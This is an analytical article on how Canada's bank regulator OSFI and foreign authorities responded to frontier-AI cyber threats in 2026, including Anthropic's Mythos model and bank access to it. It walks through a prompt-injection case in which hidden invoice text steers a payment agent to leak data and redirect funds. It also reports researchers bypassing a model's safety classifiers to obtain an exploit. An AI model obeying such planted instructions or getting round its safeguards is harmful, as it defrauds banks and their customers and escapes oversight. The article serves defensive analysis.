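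The bulletin has 33 measures in six areas, almost twice as many as in April, but the wording is weaker. In April, OSFI used "we expect" and "should" a few times. In the bulletin, it wrote only that institutions "can" assess their controls and "can consider" the measures. All nine related documents listed in the bulletin date from March 2026 or earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos. This is consistent with OSFI having worked on the bulletin long before Reuters sent its questions.

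Its advice on agents is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a bank has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with orders and pays them. A criminal sends an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to email the bank's supplier list to an outside address and to send the payment to a new account. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. A bank can't count on the model to ignore them, so most of OSFI's controls would limit what a misled agent can do:

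| Control | Failure it guards against | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Nobody can tell whether a person or an agent acted | The payment appears in the records under the agent's own name, and the bank can lock out the agent without locking out an employee |
| Least privilege, meaning only the access the job requires | A misled agent reaches unrelated systems | The agent can read invoices and orders but cannot open customers' accounts |
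| Short-lived credentials | A thief keeps using a stolen password or key | The agent's key expires when the job ends, perhaps after 15 minutes |
| A list of permitted tools | An agent combines harmless tools into a harmful sequence | The agent has no email tool, so it cannot send the supplier list to anyone |
| Approval points | An agent makes a serious mistake before anyone notices | A person has to confirm any payment to a new account |
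| Logs and regular reviews of access | Bad behaviour goes unseen, or an agent keeps access it no longer needs | A reviewer notices several suppliers' payments going to one new account |
| Manual fallbacks | The agent or its supplier fails and the work stops | Staff can still pay invoices by hand |

Short-lived credentials look especially worthwhile because AI models under test over the summer reached real systems mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Those passwords would not have worked if they had expired.

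Approval points are harder to get right. If the agent handles 2,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes about 67 hours a day, the work of nine full-time employees, so the bank would save little by using an agent. It could require approval only for payments above $10,000, but a criminal could then send invoices for $9,000. People who approve hundreds of similar requests a day also tend to stop reading them. OSFI wants approval for "high-impact" actions but leaves each bank to decide which those are, so two banks could follow the same advice and end up with very different controls.

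Manual fallbacks can also become unreliable, because people forget how to do work they no longer do. OSFI therefore suggests that institutions test what happens when their AI fails. It also warns of "correlated impacts across institutions". If several banks build their customer service on one company's model, an outage at that company disrupts all of them. OSFI suggests that banks work out how easily they could switch suppliers and tell their boards where they depend heavily on one.

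A bank may not know about all of these dependencies, because its payroll or fraud-detection supplier may use the same model. OSFI suggests that institutions "enforce an obligation" on suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI. A small trust company will find that hard to do with a large cloud provider that offers only standard terms.

The bulletin also covers software. Models can reproduce insecure patterns from the code in their training data, so OSFI wants banks to check AI-written code for vulnerabilities before putting it into service. OSFI also points out that a supplier's model update can change how an AI system behaves, even if the bank has changed nothing. It therefore suggests that banks apply their normal software change controls to models, data and agents too.

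### Using frontier models to patch faster

In July, OSFI also partly filled a gap in its April advice by recommending that institutions use AI, "including advanced frontier models", to prioritise risks and accelerate patching.

Prioritising may well be the more valuable of these. Attackers exploit fewer than one in a hundred disclosed flaws, so a bank gains most by finding the dangerous ones early. In the earlier example of a bank that patches every 30 days and tests for 5, a flaw stays open for 20 days on average, including 15 days while the bank waits for its next patch cycle. If a model identified an urgent patch on the day it was released and the bank began testing immediately, the flaw would be open only for the 5 days of testing.

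This only works if the model can tell which flaws are urgent, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Anthropic's public ledger, Mythos rated about nine in ten flaws high or critical, far more than the software's maintainers did. A bank that treated nine-tenths of its patches as emergencies still wouldn't know which to install first, and its staff would be more tired. The bank would probably do better to give the model details that a general severity rating leaves out, such as which machines run the software and whether outsiders can reach them.

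But a model with those details holds a list of the bank's unrepaired weaknesses, which an attacker would want to steal. The bank should therefore apply OSFI's controls on agents to its patching agent before almost any other agent. OSFI also suggests feeding data from AI systems into security tools that can block access or isolate machines automatically. It does not explain how this fits with human approval for high-impact actions, a tension already present in the April bulletin.

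### From mortgages to frontier AI

Each spring OSFI publishes an Annual Risk Outlook, which describes the main risks to the financial system and what the agency plans to do about them. The edition of 14 April 2026 came out a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. In it OSFI named three top risks:

- Mortgages and other lending secured by homes. About 3.1 million mortgages, 52% of the total, would come up for renewal by the end of 2027, and OSFI expected many of the borrowers to face much higher payments.
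- Non-bank financial institutions, such as hedge funds and private lenders. Banks lend to them, so their losses can spread to banks.
- Funding and liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to raise cash when depositors or markets lose confidence.

OSFI covered AI and cyber risk under a fourth heading, "Other risks". It wrote that attackers were using AI-enabled tools that increased "both the speed and scale" at which threats could appear. It also expected flaws in common software to remain "the most persistent and high-impact technology risk". OSFI had therefore made most of the April email's warning two weeks earlier, but had not yet concluded that institutions had much less time.

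Ranking mortgages higher was reasonable given the evidence at the time. OSFI could count the renewals and see that delinquencies were rising, but it had no comparable data on AI-driven attacks. It also wrote that the risks able to do material harm "do not change dramatically year to year", which describes mortgage risk fairly well but not AI risk.

OSFI still planned work on cyber risk despite the lower ranking. Its programme for the year included "intelligence-led" tests, which imitate the methods of real attackers, and reviews of selected institutions. It planned to examine the cyber defences of institutions that reported significant incidents, and to check whether institutions were ready for the September deadline under Guideline E-21. It would look at cloud services at the largest banks and follow up on weaknesses in their continuity plans. At smaller banks, it would look at third-party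 risk and check whether they had fixed technology problems that supervisors had already found.

These reviews could produce the figures missing from both bulletins, especially how long banks take to install a patch. OSFI would not have to publish the figures, but it would need them to decide how strict a minimum standard should be.

OSFI also planned to monitor how some property and casualty insurers write cyber insurance. A wave of AI-driven attacks could hit these insurers' own systems and produce claims from many customers at once. Insuring hundreds of unrelated businesses spreads the risk less than it appears to if those businesses all run the same software.

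On 8 October OSFI (2026) published its semi-annual update under the headline "OSFI releases fall risk update focused on frontier AI". According to CityNews' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026), a Canadian Press report, OSFI found that geopolitical uncertainty, economic change and rapid technological advances had all increased risk. The update focused on how frontier AI could amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks. OSFI told institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing as AI improves.

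The two bulletins had already covered those subjects, so OSFI mostly changed how much importance it gave them. Frontier AI did not really replace the April priorities either. OSFI had warned in April that liquidity could deteriorate rapidly if depositors and markets lost confidence in institutions. A cyberattack that kept a bank's customers out of their accounts for several days might well damage its reputation enough to cause that loss of confidence, and with it a funding problem.

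OSFI says it may publish an autumn update if risks "substantially evolve", but 2026 was at least the third year in a row in which it published one, so the existence of an update is weak evidence of unusual alarm. In autumn 2024, OSFI reported that AI risks and risks to operational resilience had intensified. Its 2025 update was about resilience during global trade uncertainty, and the following spring it listed AI among the "other risks". OSFI has moved AI up and down its list of risks before, but the October 2026 update appears to be the first it built around AI.

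### The proposed safety code

The day before the update came out, Peter Routledge, the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, spoke at a Global Risk Institute conference in Toronto. Chouiekh (2026) reports in *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* that OSFI had mostly left banks' use of AI alone but was now considering minimum standards for it. Routledge called the possible standards a "safety code".

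He gave two main reasons. One was that criminals could use Mythos and other frontier models for cyberattacks or other illicit activity. The other was the spread of AI agents that work with little human oversight. "That's frightening," he told reporters.

The plan was at a very early stage, with no draft or approved timetable, though Routledge said a consultation could begin as early as spring 2027. He thought Canadian banks were generally prepared for AI risks, but that some were further ahead than others. OSFI wanted a "minimum level of safety or resilience" across the system to make weaknesses at one institution less likely to spread.

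This is a better argument for a minimum standard than the danger of AI by itself. A bank has good reason to protect itself, but less reason to spend money protecting its competitors. Suppose faster patching would cost a bank $10 million a year and save it $8 million in expected losses. It would also save other institutions $5 million, because attackers could no longer reach them through this bank. The spending would save the system $13 million, but the bank itself would lose $2 million, so optional advice may not persuade it.

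Routledge was more optimistic in the October update. In the CityNews report, he describes resilience as a competitive advantage, much as he had called it a "strategic advantage" in OSFI's update a year earlier. That is partly true, since customers do leave unreliable banks. But if this advantage were enough of an incentive, banks would invest enough in resilience without a code.

It is not yet clear what the code would cover. Chouiekh describes the standards as covering how banks use AI, which would address Routledge's worry about agents but not his worry about Mythos. Requiring every agent to have its own identity would not stop a criminal from exploiting an unpatched server. To address the Mythos threat, OSFI would need other standards, such as how quickly banks must patch internet-facing systems or restore payments after an attack. The phrase "safety or resilience" is broad enough to include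 these.

The choice also affects whether OSFI can keep calling itself "technology-neutral", as it did in its July reply to Reuters. A code that applied only to AI would treat a bank differently depending on its tools, which neutrality usually rules out. A requirement to restore payments within a certain number of hours would apply whether an AI model, a human hacker or a bad patch had caused the failure, and it would take longer to become outdated.

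Routledge said the code would go beyond OSFI's earlier publications on AI and would probably build on its work with the Financial Industry Forum on AI and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The forum brought together more than 170 people from banks, insurers, universities, consumer groups and government, according to Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks*. Its latest four workshops ran from May to November 2025, ending about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The forum's conclusions about banks' own use of AI may still hold, but OSFI will need newer evidence on how attackers use it.

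Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 ministers at the end of August asking institutions to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

OSFI also has to find people who can write and enforce such a code. Routledge said the agency had enough staff overall but needed more AI specialists and would give priority to hiring them, at a time when federal agencies were under pressure to cap their staff numbers. A supervisor who cannot judge whether an AI agent has been tested well will have to rely on the bank's or the supplier's account of the test. OSFI had itself warned banks' senior managers in July against relying too heavily on suppliers' assessments.

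### Where Guideline E-23 fits

The code is still an idea, but Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It concerns model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and estimate how much they might lose. AI makes model risk harder to manage because it is often difficult to explain why an AI model gave a particular answer.

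OSFI's *Annual Risk Outlook* update for 2024–25 called the revision of this guideline a "first step" in strengthening its guidance on AI. OSFI published the new text in September 2025 (BLG, *OSFI's Q3 quarterly release*, 2025). Institutions are supposed to track the models they use, assess each one's risk, review it before use and monitor it afterwards. In July, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

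Guideline E-23 has more weight than the bulletins because OSFI expects institutions to follow its guidelines. The July bulletin refers readers to E-23 for the risks that come from AI models' varied data and complex techniques. A bank that uses an AI model to approve loans could reject every measure in the bulletin, but it would still have to show its supervisors that it manages the model properly.

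But E-23 addresses only part of what worried Routledge. It covers the quality of a bank's models, so a bank could comply fully and still take a month to patch its servers. It is also an imperfect fit for agents. A model that scores loan applications does damage when its scores are wrong, and a bank can look for errors by comparing the scores with what borrowers later do, but an agent can do damage through its access to other systems even if its answers are usually right. The optional controls in the July bulletin are more useful for that risk.

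The guideline's timeline also gives an idea of how slowly a safety code might arrive. OSFI gave institutions about 20 months between publishing E-23 and the date it takes effect. If OSFI consulted on a code in the spring of 2027, published the final version that autumn and allowed the same time to prepare, the code would take effect in mid-2029. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow almost twentyfold during the 20 months of preparation alone.

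OSFI could move faster by giving banks less time to comply or by starting with a few requirements that most large banks already meet. It could also issue a regulatory notice, which needs no consultation, but there is no sign that it has done so for frontier AI. This suggests that OSFI either doesn't consider the danger that urgent or would rather consult the industry before setting figures it might get wrong.

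### Routledge on taking more risk

Less than four weeks after raising the idea of a code, Routledge seemed to argue the opposite. *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that on 2 November he said OSFI might have gone too far in protecting the financial system and was raising its tolerance for risk. He warned that if regulation focused only on stability, "the industry itself will stop innovating". He thought Canada could cope with bank failures if they were rare and limited.

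OSFI had already acted in June, when it lowered the domestic stability buffer, extra capital that the largest banks must hold, from 3.5% to 3% of their risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $500 billion of such assets, that reduces the requirement by $2.5 billion. In September Routledge had also said OSFI would look at easing capital requirements for smaller lenders and making it simpler for new companies to enter the market.

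A regulator can sensibly allow banks to take more lending risk while asking for stronger cyber defences, because capital absorbs losses, such as those from bad loans, but can't bring a payment system back online. Routledge's condition that failures be limited also supports this approach. When a small lender fails because of its own bad loans, its rivals can usually carry on, but a flaw in software that many banks share could stop them all at once.

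Routledge may see it similarly. OSFI (2026) announced that he would speak on 27 October about AI in Canadian finance, including how resilience could "support responsible innovation".

The conflict is harder to avoid for the small lenders and newcomers that OSFI wants to encourage, because much of the cost of security is fixed. A compliance programme that costs $2 million a year is negligible for a bank that earns $10 billion, but takes a fifth of the profit of a lender that earns $10 million. OSFI could set lighter requirements for small institutions, as regulators often do, but a small lender may run the same software as the big banks and connect to some of the same systems, so attackers could use it as a way in. Lighter requirements would leave open the weakness that Routledge wants a minimum standard to close.

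## How Canadian banks responded and whether they could use Mythos

In its online frontier AI bulletin, dated April 2026, OSFI warned of a "widening capability gap" between attackers who adopt the technology and institutions that do not use AI for defence. The public part of its 29 April email contains no such warning. When OSFI sent that email, no Canadian bank was publicly known to have access to Claude Mythos. By December, Canadian banks could apply online for a newer version, but none appears to have announced using one.

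### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic decided who could join. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), new partners also had to meet its security requirements before they got access. These requirements matter because a criminal who stole a partner's login could also use the model.

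Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was not a formal threshold, but Canada has only a little over 40 million people. A Canadian bank would therefore look less urgent by this measure than a company whose software runs in hundreds of banks.

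Some big American banks had early access to Mythos. JPMorgan Chase was the only one Anthropic had named, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, but a source said Bank of America had also been included from the start. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts in April that his bank was "permissioned" to use the model. Anthropic's regional head said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (16 April 2026) that British institutions would get it within a week.

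### What Canada got in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, confirmed the same day that the Canadian government had joined. The government has access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. Solomon said this would help the country's cyber defenders test systems and strengthen protections for critical infrastructure and Canadian institutions.

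That helps banks only indirectly. If the Cyber Centre finds a flaw in a product that many banks use, it can report the flaw to the manufacturer and warn the banks. It could search a bank's own software only if the bank gave it the code.

Solomon also told reporters that Glasswing "allows companies to have access to Mythos". iPhone in Canada took this to mean that select Canadian companies were getting the model (*Canada Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Early Claude Mythos AI Access*, 2026), but Solomon seems only to have been describing the programme. He would not name any Canadian participants (Reevely and Osman, *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, 2026). Tech Newsday reports that he could not disclose which companies had access, "if any" (*Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing*, 2026).

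Anthropic also declined to name Canadian participants. A spokesperson told BetaKit that the company was limiting access to national security and to operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare. The absence of banks from those examples is weak evidence that Anthropic turned them away, because it was deliberately adding industries that its first group had mostly lacked and it already had several banks.

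In July, Reuters could not establish which Canadian banks, if any, were using Mythos. None of the banks asked would say, according to The Next Web, and no confirmation seems to have appeared in the news since. Their silence doesn't show whether they have access, because a bank with Mythos may not want to reveal that it has a new list of its own weaknesses, while a bank without it has little reason to tell customers that JPMorgan is better equipped.

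### How access widened after April

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Fable 5's general release is often dated to July because both models became unavailable three days after launch and returned only on 1 July.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What a Canadian bank outside Glasswing could do |
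|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations | Install the patches that others produced |
| 9 June | Fable 5 went on general release | Use the new model, with most security work blocked |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Go back to older models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | Use it again, with a stricter filter |
| 21 August | Anthropic opened Mythos 5 scans to business customers on its Enterprise plan | Scan its own code and receive suggested patches |
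| 6 October | Anthropic extended its verification programme to Mythos | Apply to use Mythos directly |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out | Use the first, apply for the second |

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It would happen far more often to a bank's security team, because the classifiers block ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives searching for vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request. So in July a Canadian bank could use a model as capable as Mythos for almost everything except the security work Mythos was famous for.

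The suspension began when researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several flaws and write code to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

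Nationality affected how quickly organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The US government approved access for a group of American organisations on 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic was still seeking permission for its other partners, including those abroad. The Cyber Centre, which had joined less than two weeks before the order, was presumably among those still waiting.

The August change probably matters most for an ordinary bank. Anthropic's Claude Security tool uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and lists flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve every patch, and the customer cannot tell the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that giving people only the results is much safer than giving them direct access to the model. The bank must still show its source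 code to Anthropic, an American company that by default keeps traffic on these models for 30 days.

### The terms in December 2026

As of December, anyone can use Fable 5.2, with flagged security questions still going to Opus 4.8 in most applications. For Mythos 5.2, a bank has to apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | What it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
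|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking and ranking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits and staging authorised attacks on the bank's own systems | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems, such as those that transfer money between banks | 25 | None |

Anthropic accepts provincial ID cards as proof of identity, so it presumably expects some Canadian applicants. It reviews each top-tier application together with the US government. A Canadian bank that wanted to use that tier to test an interbank transfer system would therefore need a review involving a foreign government.

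From 15 December, a bank that wants Mythos will need phishing-resistant login even at the lowest tier. OSFI has only suggested in writing that banks consider it.

Many banks may not need Mythos. Anthropic says customers can use its generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining the programme. Those tasks cover most of the uses OSFI suggested for frontier models in July.

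Mythos also has less of a lead over Anthropic's other models than it had in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test based on rediscovering known vulnerabilities, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, slightly better than the previous Mythos at 78.3%. A verified bank can get Opus 5.5 with reduced safeguards, though probably not with all of them off.

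### What the banks said and did

In July, several banks referred Reuters' questions to the Canadian Bankers Association, the industry's lobby group. The association said banks had invested heavily to protect the financial system and were complying with OSFI's requirements on managing cyber risk and reporting incidents. The Next Web called this "a sentence that answers a different question", which is fair, because a bank could comply with every requirement and still be slow to patch its software.

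Bruce Ross, who leads RBC's AI group, was more forthcoming in June, before the email became public. He told Reuters that Mythos underscored a shift in cyberattacks. He said methods of attack can now appear as soon as someone identifies a flaw, so organisations had to respond rapidly. The industry was "building our own AI defences" in response, he said, and would continue to.

The Next Web objected that this defence, using AI against AI, was "more of the thing causing the problem". But OSFI had recommended AI for detection and response, and attackers would not slow down if a bank declined to use it. Ross's remark was too general, since Ross did not say what RBC had built, whether anyone had tested it against an AI-driven attack, or which company's models it used.

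Neither Ross nor the association gave a spending figure, a test result or a count of incidents. Total cybersecurity budgets would not show much about how a bank responded, since it can spend heavily on monitoring without changing its patching schedule. The number of days a bank takes to repair a serious flaw would be more useful.

The clearest action banks have announced concerns a different danger, personal AI agents with direct access to clients' accounts. In late October BMO, CIBC, RBC and TD said they would block that access for agents such as Meta's Muse assistant, according to Lagerquist (2026), in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*. MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) links the decision to reports from American banks of unauthorised activity. On 13 November Chouiekh reported in The Logic that BMO was also telling its American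 clients to confirm they had cut off agents' access.

Faster patching cannot solve the problem of customers giving AI agents their banking passwords. The bank sees a valid login and may be unable to tell whether the customer, a helpful agent or an agent following a criminal's hidden instructions is moving the money. Blocking agents is a quick but crude solution, and it does not stop an attacker who uses a model like Mythos to break into the bank's servers.

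The July coverage also discussed the banks' plans to profit from AI, which are a separate matter. Reuters reported that RBC, TD and BMO have outlined plans to earn millions from their AI investments as they move from experiments to chatbots and internal tools. Scotiabank, CIBC and National Bank have also disclosed AI projects. None of this is evidence of better security. RBC, TD and BMO also want to rely less on outside suppliers' tools, which could leave them with more of their own code to defend.

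### Did the restriction protect banks?

Solomon called holding Mythos back "the responsible path" because it gave defenders a head start, Tech Newsday reported. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Banks everywhere stood to benefit from the repairs, since the first partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google.

Whether exclusion hurt a bank depends on whose software it ran. Suppose a bank's mortgage system runs on a Microsoft server, uses an open-source library and includes a million lines of code the bank wrote itself. Microsoft can search its own product with Mythos, and Anthropic may scan the library, but nobody outside the bank will look for flaws in the bank's own code. Attackers usually can't read that code, which makes its flaws harder to find, but an employee could leak it or an intruder could copy it.

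Partners also learned of flaws in their own products before anyone else did. An excluded bank heard about them only when the patch came out, when criminals learned of them too. So for most of its software, the bank relied on others to find the flaws, and then had to install the patches before criminals could exploit them.

The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close on several tests. In the same announcement Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number.

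A short restriction was defensible because independent tests had shown a real jump in the ability to build exploits, and an immediate open release would have given that ability to criminals while maintainers were still struggling with the first reports. BetaKit reports that some critics saw the restriction as marketing, and scarcity probably did help Anthropic's reputation. The June expansion came a day after the company confidentially filed to go public. It is harder to justify that ordinary banks had to wait until late August for Mythos-based scans of their own code, since that use gives an attacker relatively little.

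### Carney's comparison with 2008

On 14 June, during a visit to Ireland, Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that the suspension of Mythos and Fable that month was an example of what could happen with "over-reliance on certain models". Carney had led the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis and later the Bank of England.

Platt and Seal (2026) report in *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, published by Bloomberg, that Carney drew an analogy to the 2008 crisis and the links between banks that it exposed. "We have similar things in terms of model risk", he said, and the remedy was to look for redundancy and diversity. In *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, Gillies and Ma (2026) quote him making the point more plainly: "It is never a good idea to have one option."

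Carney used "model risk" to mean that a model might work perfectly and then become unavailable. OSFI's Guideline E-23 uses the term differently, for the risk that models are wrong or misused. For banks, OSFI's rules on outside suppliers are closer to the problem Carney described.

Before 2008, many banks looked safe individually but had similar investments and owed each other money, so they got into trouble together. Banks that all use one AI model for fraud checks would likewise lose it on the same day. The analogy is weaker on how trouble spreads, because in 2008 one bank's losses became its creditors' losses, whereas a bank that loses an AI model can carry on if its staff still know how to do the work.

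Few banks could have come to depend on Fable 5 before the June suspension, because it had been out for only three days. A ban on a model that had run a bank's security alerts for two years would disrupt the bank much more.

OSFI sent its email more than six weeks before Carney made his comparison, so the dates don't support The Next Web's later claim that the email suggested regulators had stopped treating the comparison as a metaphor. The email's visible text is also about having less time to deal with risks, while Carney was worried about losing access to AI models.

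Banks would find it hard to diversify their AI suppliers. Paying for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would protect a bank if one company had an outage, but all three are American. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, said Washington could cut off access to future OpenAI and Google models as well. Nobody can switch off an open model that a bank has already downloaded, but the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the American ones. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney's government had announced a $2.3 billion AI strategy, including a national supercomputer, ten days before his remarks. Canada could run a model on the supercomputer, but banks would still need one good enough to defend them.

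## How other financial authorities warned their banks

OSFI was one of the first financial authorities to write to its banks about frontier AI. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) compares the responses of authorities in 11 jurisdictions. It is a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports bank and insurance supervisors. Of the responses it dates exactly, only two came before OSFI's email of 29 April. Both were on 24 April, when South Africa's central bank wrote to its financial sector and Japan's finance minister called for faster patching. American officials had met bank chiefs privately before then.

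Australia's warning followed OSFI's by a day. Britain's came in mid-May, Hong Kong's at the start of June and the euro area's in July. OSFI issued its warning almost ten weeks before the European Central Bank (ECB), which asked much more of its banks.

### Public letters and a private email

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) is OSFI's nearest counterpart, since it also supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA (2026) published its letter to every institution it regulates on 30 April. The letter reports on a review of selected large institutions in late 2025, so, like OSFI's July bulletin, it mostly concerns institutions' own use of AI. But APRA also warned of cyber threats from "high capability AI frontier models such as Anthropic Mythos".

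APRA said publicly that its institutions' timelines for patching did not consistently match the faster threats. It gave no figures, but neither of OSFI's bulletins contains even a general finding of this kind about Canadian banks.

The British, Hong Kong and euro area warnings are public too. They give advice much like that in OSFI's April bulletin and describe no weaknesses at named banks. This weakens the case for OSFI sending such advice privately.

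The comparison is a bit unfair to OSFI, because other authorities may have sent private warnings that no journalist has obtained. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the country's central bank had convened the chief executives of major financial institutions to discuss the threat. The ministry's answer gives no details of that conversation.

Only OSFI and APRA named Mythos in their warnings. APRA did so while describing its rules as "technology and vendor agnostic", and The Next Web criticised OSFI for much the same combination. The ECB avoided this by not naming Mythos. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, described a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool" in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). OSFI had made the same point in April when it called frontier AI more than a "time-limited event".

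The authorities also wrote to different people. Hong Kong and the ECB addressed chief executives, who can fund more testers or replace an old system. OSFI wrote to the technology, security and risk chiefs, who know what work is needed but may have to ask for the money. APRA set out demands on boards in its main letter and added an attachment for the same three kinds of officer that OSFI addressed.

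### Reminders, expectations and a deadline

None of these warnings created a new law, but some would be much harder for a bank to ignore than others.

Britain's warning was among the mildest. The Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury wrote in a joint statement on 15 May that financial companies "should be taking active steps" on governance, software flaws, suppliers, protection and recovery. They added in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". OSFI took almost the same position in its April bulletin.

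The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) used stronger language. Its *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2 June 2026) says banks "are expected to" review their defences on the assumption that attacks will get faster and larger. The HKMA presented this as an application of existing requirements. A code of practice for banks that Hong Kong designates as critical infrastructure took effect the same day, but it explains duties under a separate law and followed a long consultation, so it was not a response to Mythos.

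APRA also relied on existing rules, and warned that it would take "stronger supervisory action", and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against institutions that failed to manage AI risks adequately. OSFI can also act against a bank with poor security, but it did not say so in the April bulletin.

The ECB went furthest. On 7 July Buch asked the chief executives of the euro area's significant banks, which the ECB supervises directly, for an action plan by 31 October. Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources and deadlines for them, and who was responsible. Supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB would also compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

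The ECB based this on an existing EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, but it gave banks a new task with a deadline. Almost any improvement in patching would fit OSFI's advice, whereas a euro area bank that proposed only a token improvement would have its plan compared with its competitors' plans.

In return, Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The ECB would also consider adjusting inspections and other supervisory work case by case. This was sensible because the people who answer a supervisor's questions about technology are often the ones who should be fixing its problems. The British, Hong Kong and Australian documents contain no comparable concessions.

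The ECB's approach may spread beyond banks. The *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), from the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets (the European Supervisory Authorities), says that other authorities might set their expectations accordingly.

On 28 July, Singapore's central bank and banking association announced a taskforce that had been bringing members together since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). It includes the three big local banks, the stock exchange and two companies that run payment and banking services. Members will share experience, try out AI security tools and write guidance, but the announcement places no duties on banks. The taskforce resembles the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which met about Mythos in April, but deals only with AI.

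| | Date in 2026 | Audience | Did the authority publish it? | Does it name Mythos? | New duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 29 April | Technology, security and risk chiefs | Not the email; the date it posted the bulletin is unknown | Yes | None |
| Australia | 30 April | All regulated institutions | Yes | Yes | None, but a threat of enforcement |
| Britain | 15 May | Regulated financial companies and market infrastructure | Yes | No | None |
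| Hong Kong | 2 June | Chief executives of all banks | Yes | No | A review of defences, under existing rules |
| Euro area | 7 July | Chief executives of significant banks | Yes | No | An action plan by 31 October, under existing rules |
| Singapore | 28 July | The financial sector | Yes | No | None |

### How the advice differed

OSFI, the British authorities and the ECB asked banks to repair flaws faster. APRA asked for timely patching, and the HKMA asked banks to check whether their existing arrangements were still good enough. None of the five set a limit in days, so OSFI was typical in this respect. Voluntary guidance from a British group of authorities and financial companies came closest, anticipating repairs in days and sometimes hours, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

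OSFI gave more technical detail than the British authorities. It recommended phishing-resistant login and cryptographic checks on internal messages, while they referred only to "effective access management". But the British authorities suggested that companies check their insurance, a measure OSFI's bulletin does not list.

The ECB was more useful than OSFI on where to start. Buch told banks to protect internet-facing systems first, then cloud services and their own data centres, with a particular focus on critical internal systems. OSFI's 17 measures have no such order. The ECB also suggested that banks consider AI tools for finding flaws, with human oversight, and mentioned flaws in software that banks write themselves, which OSFI had left out in April.

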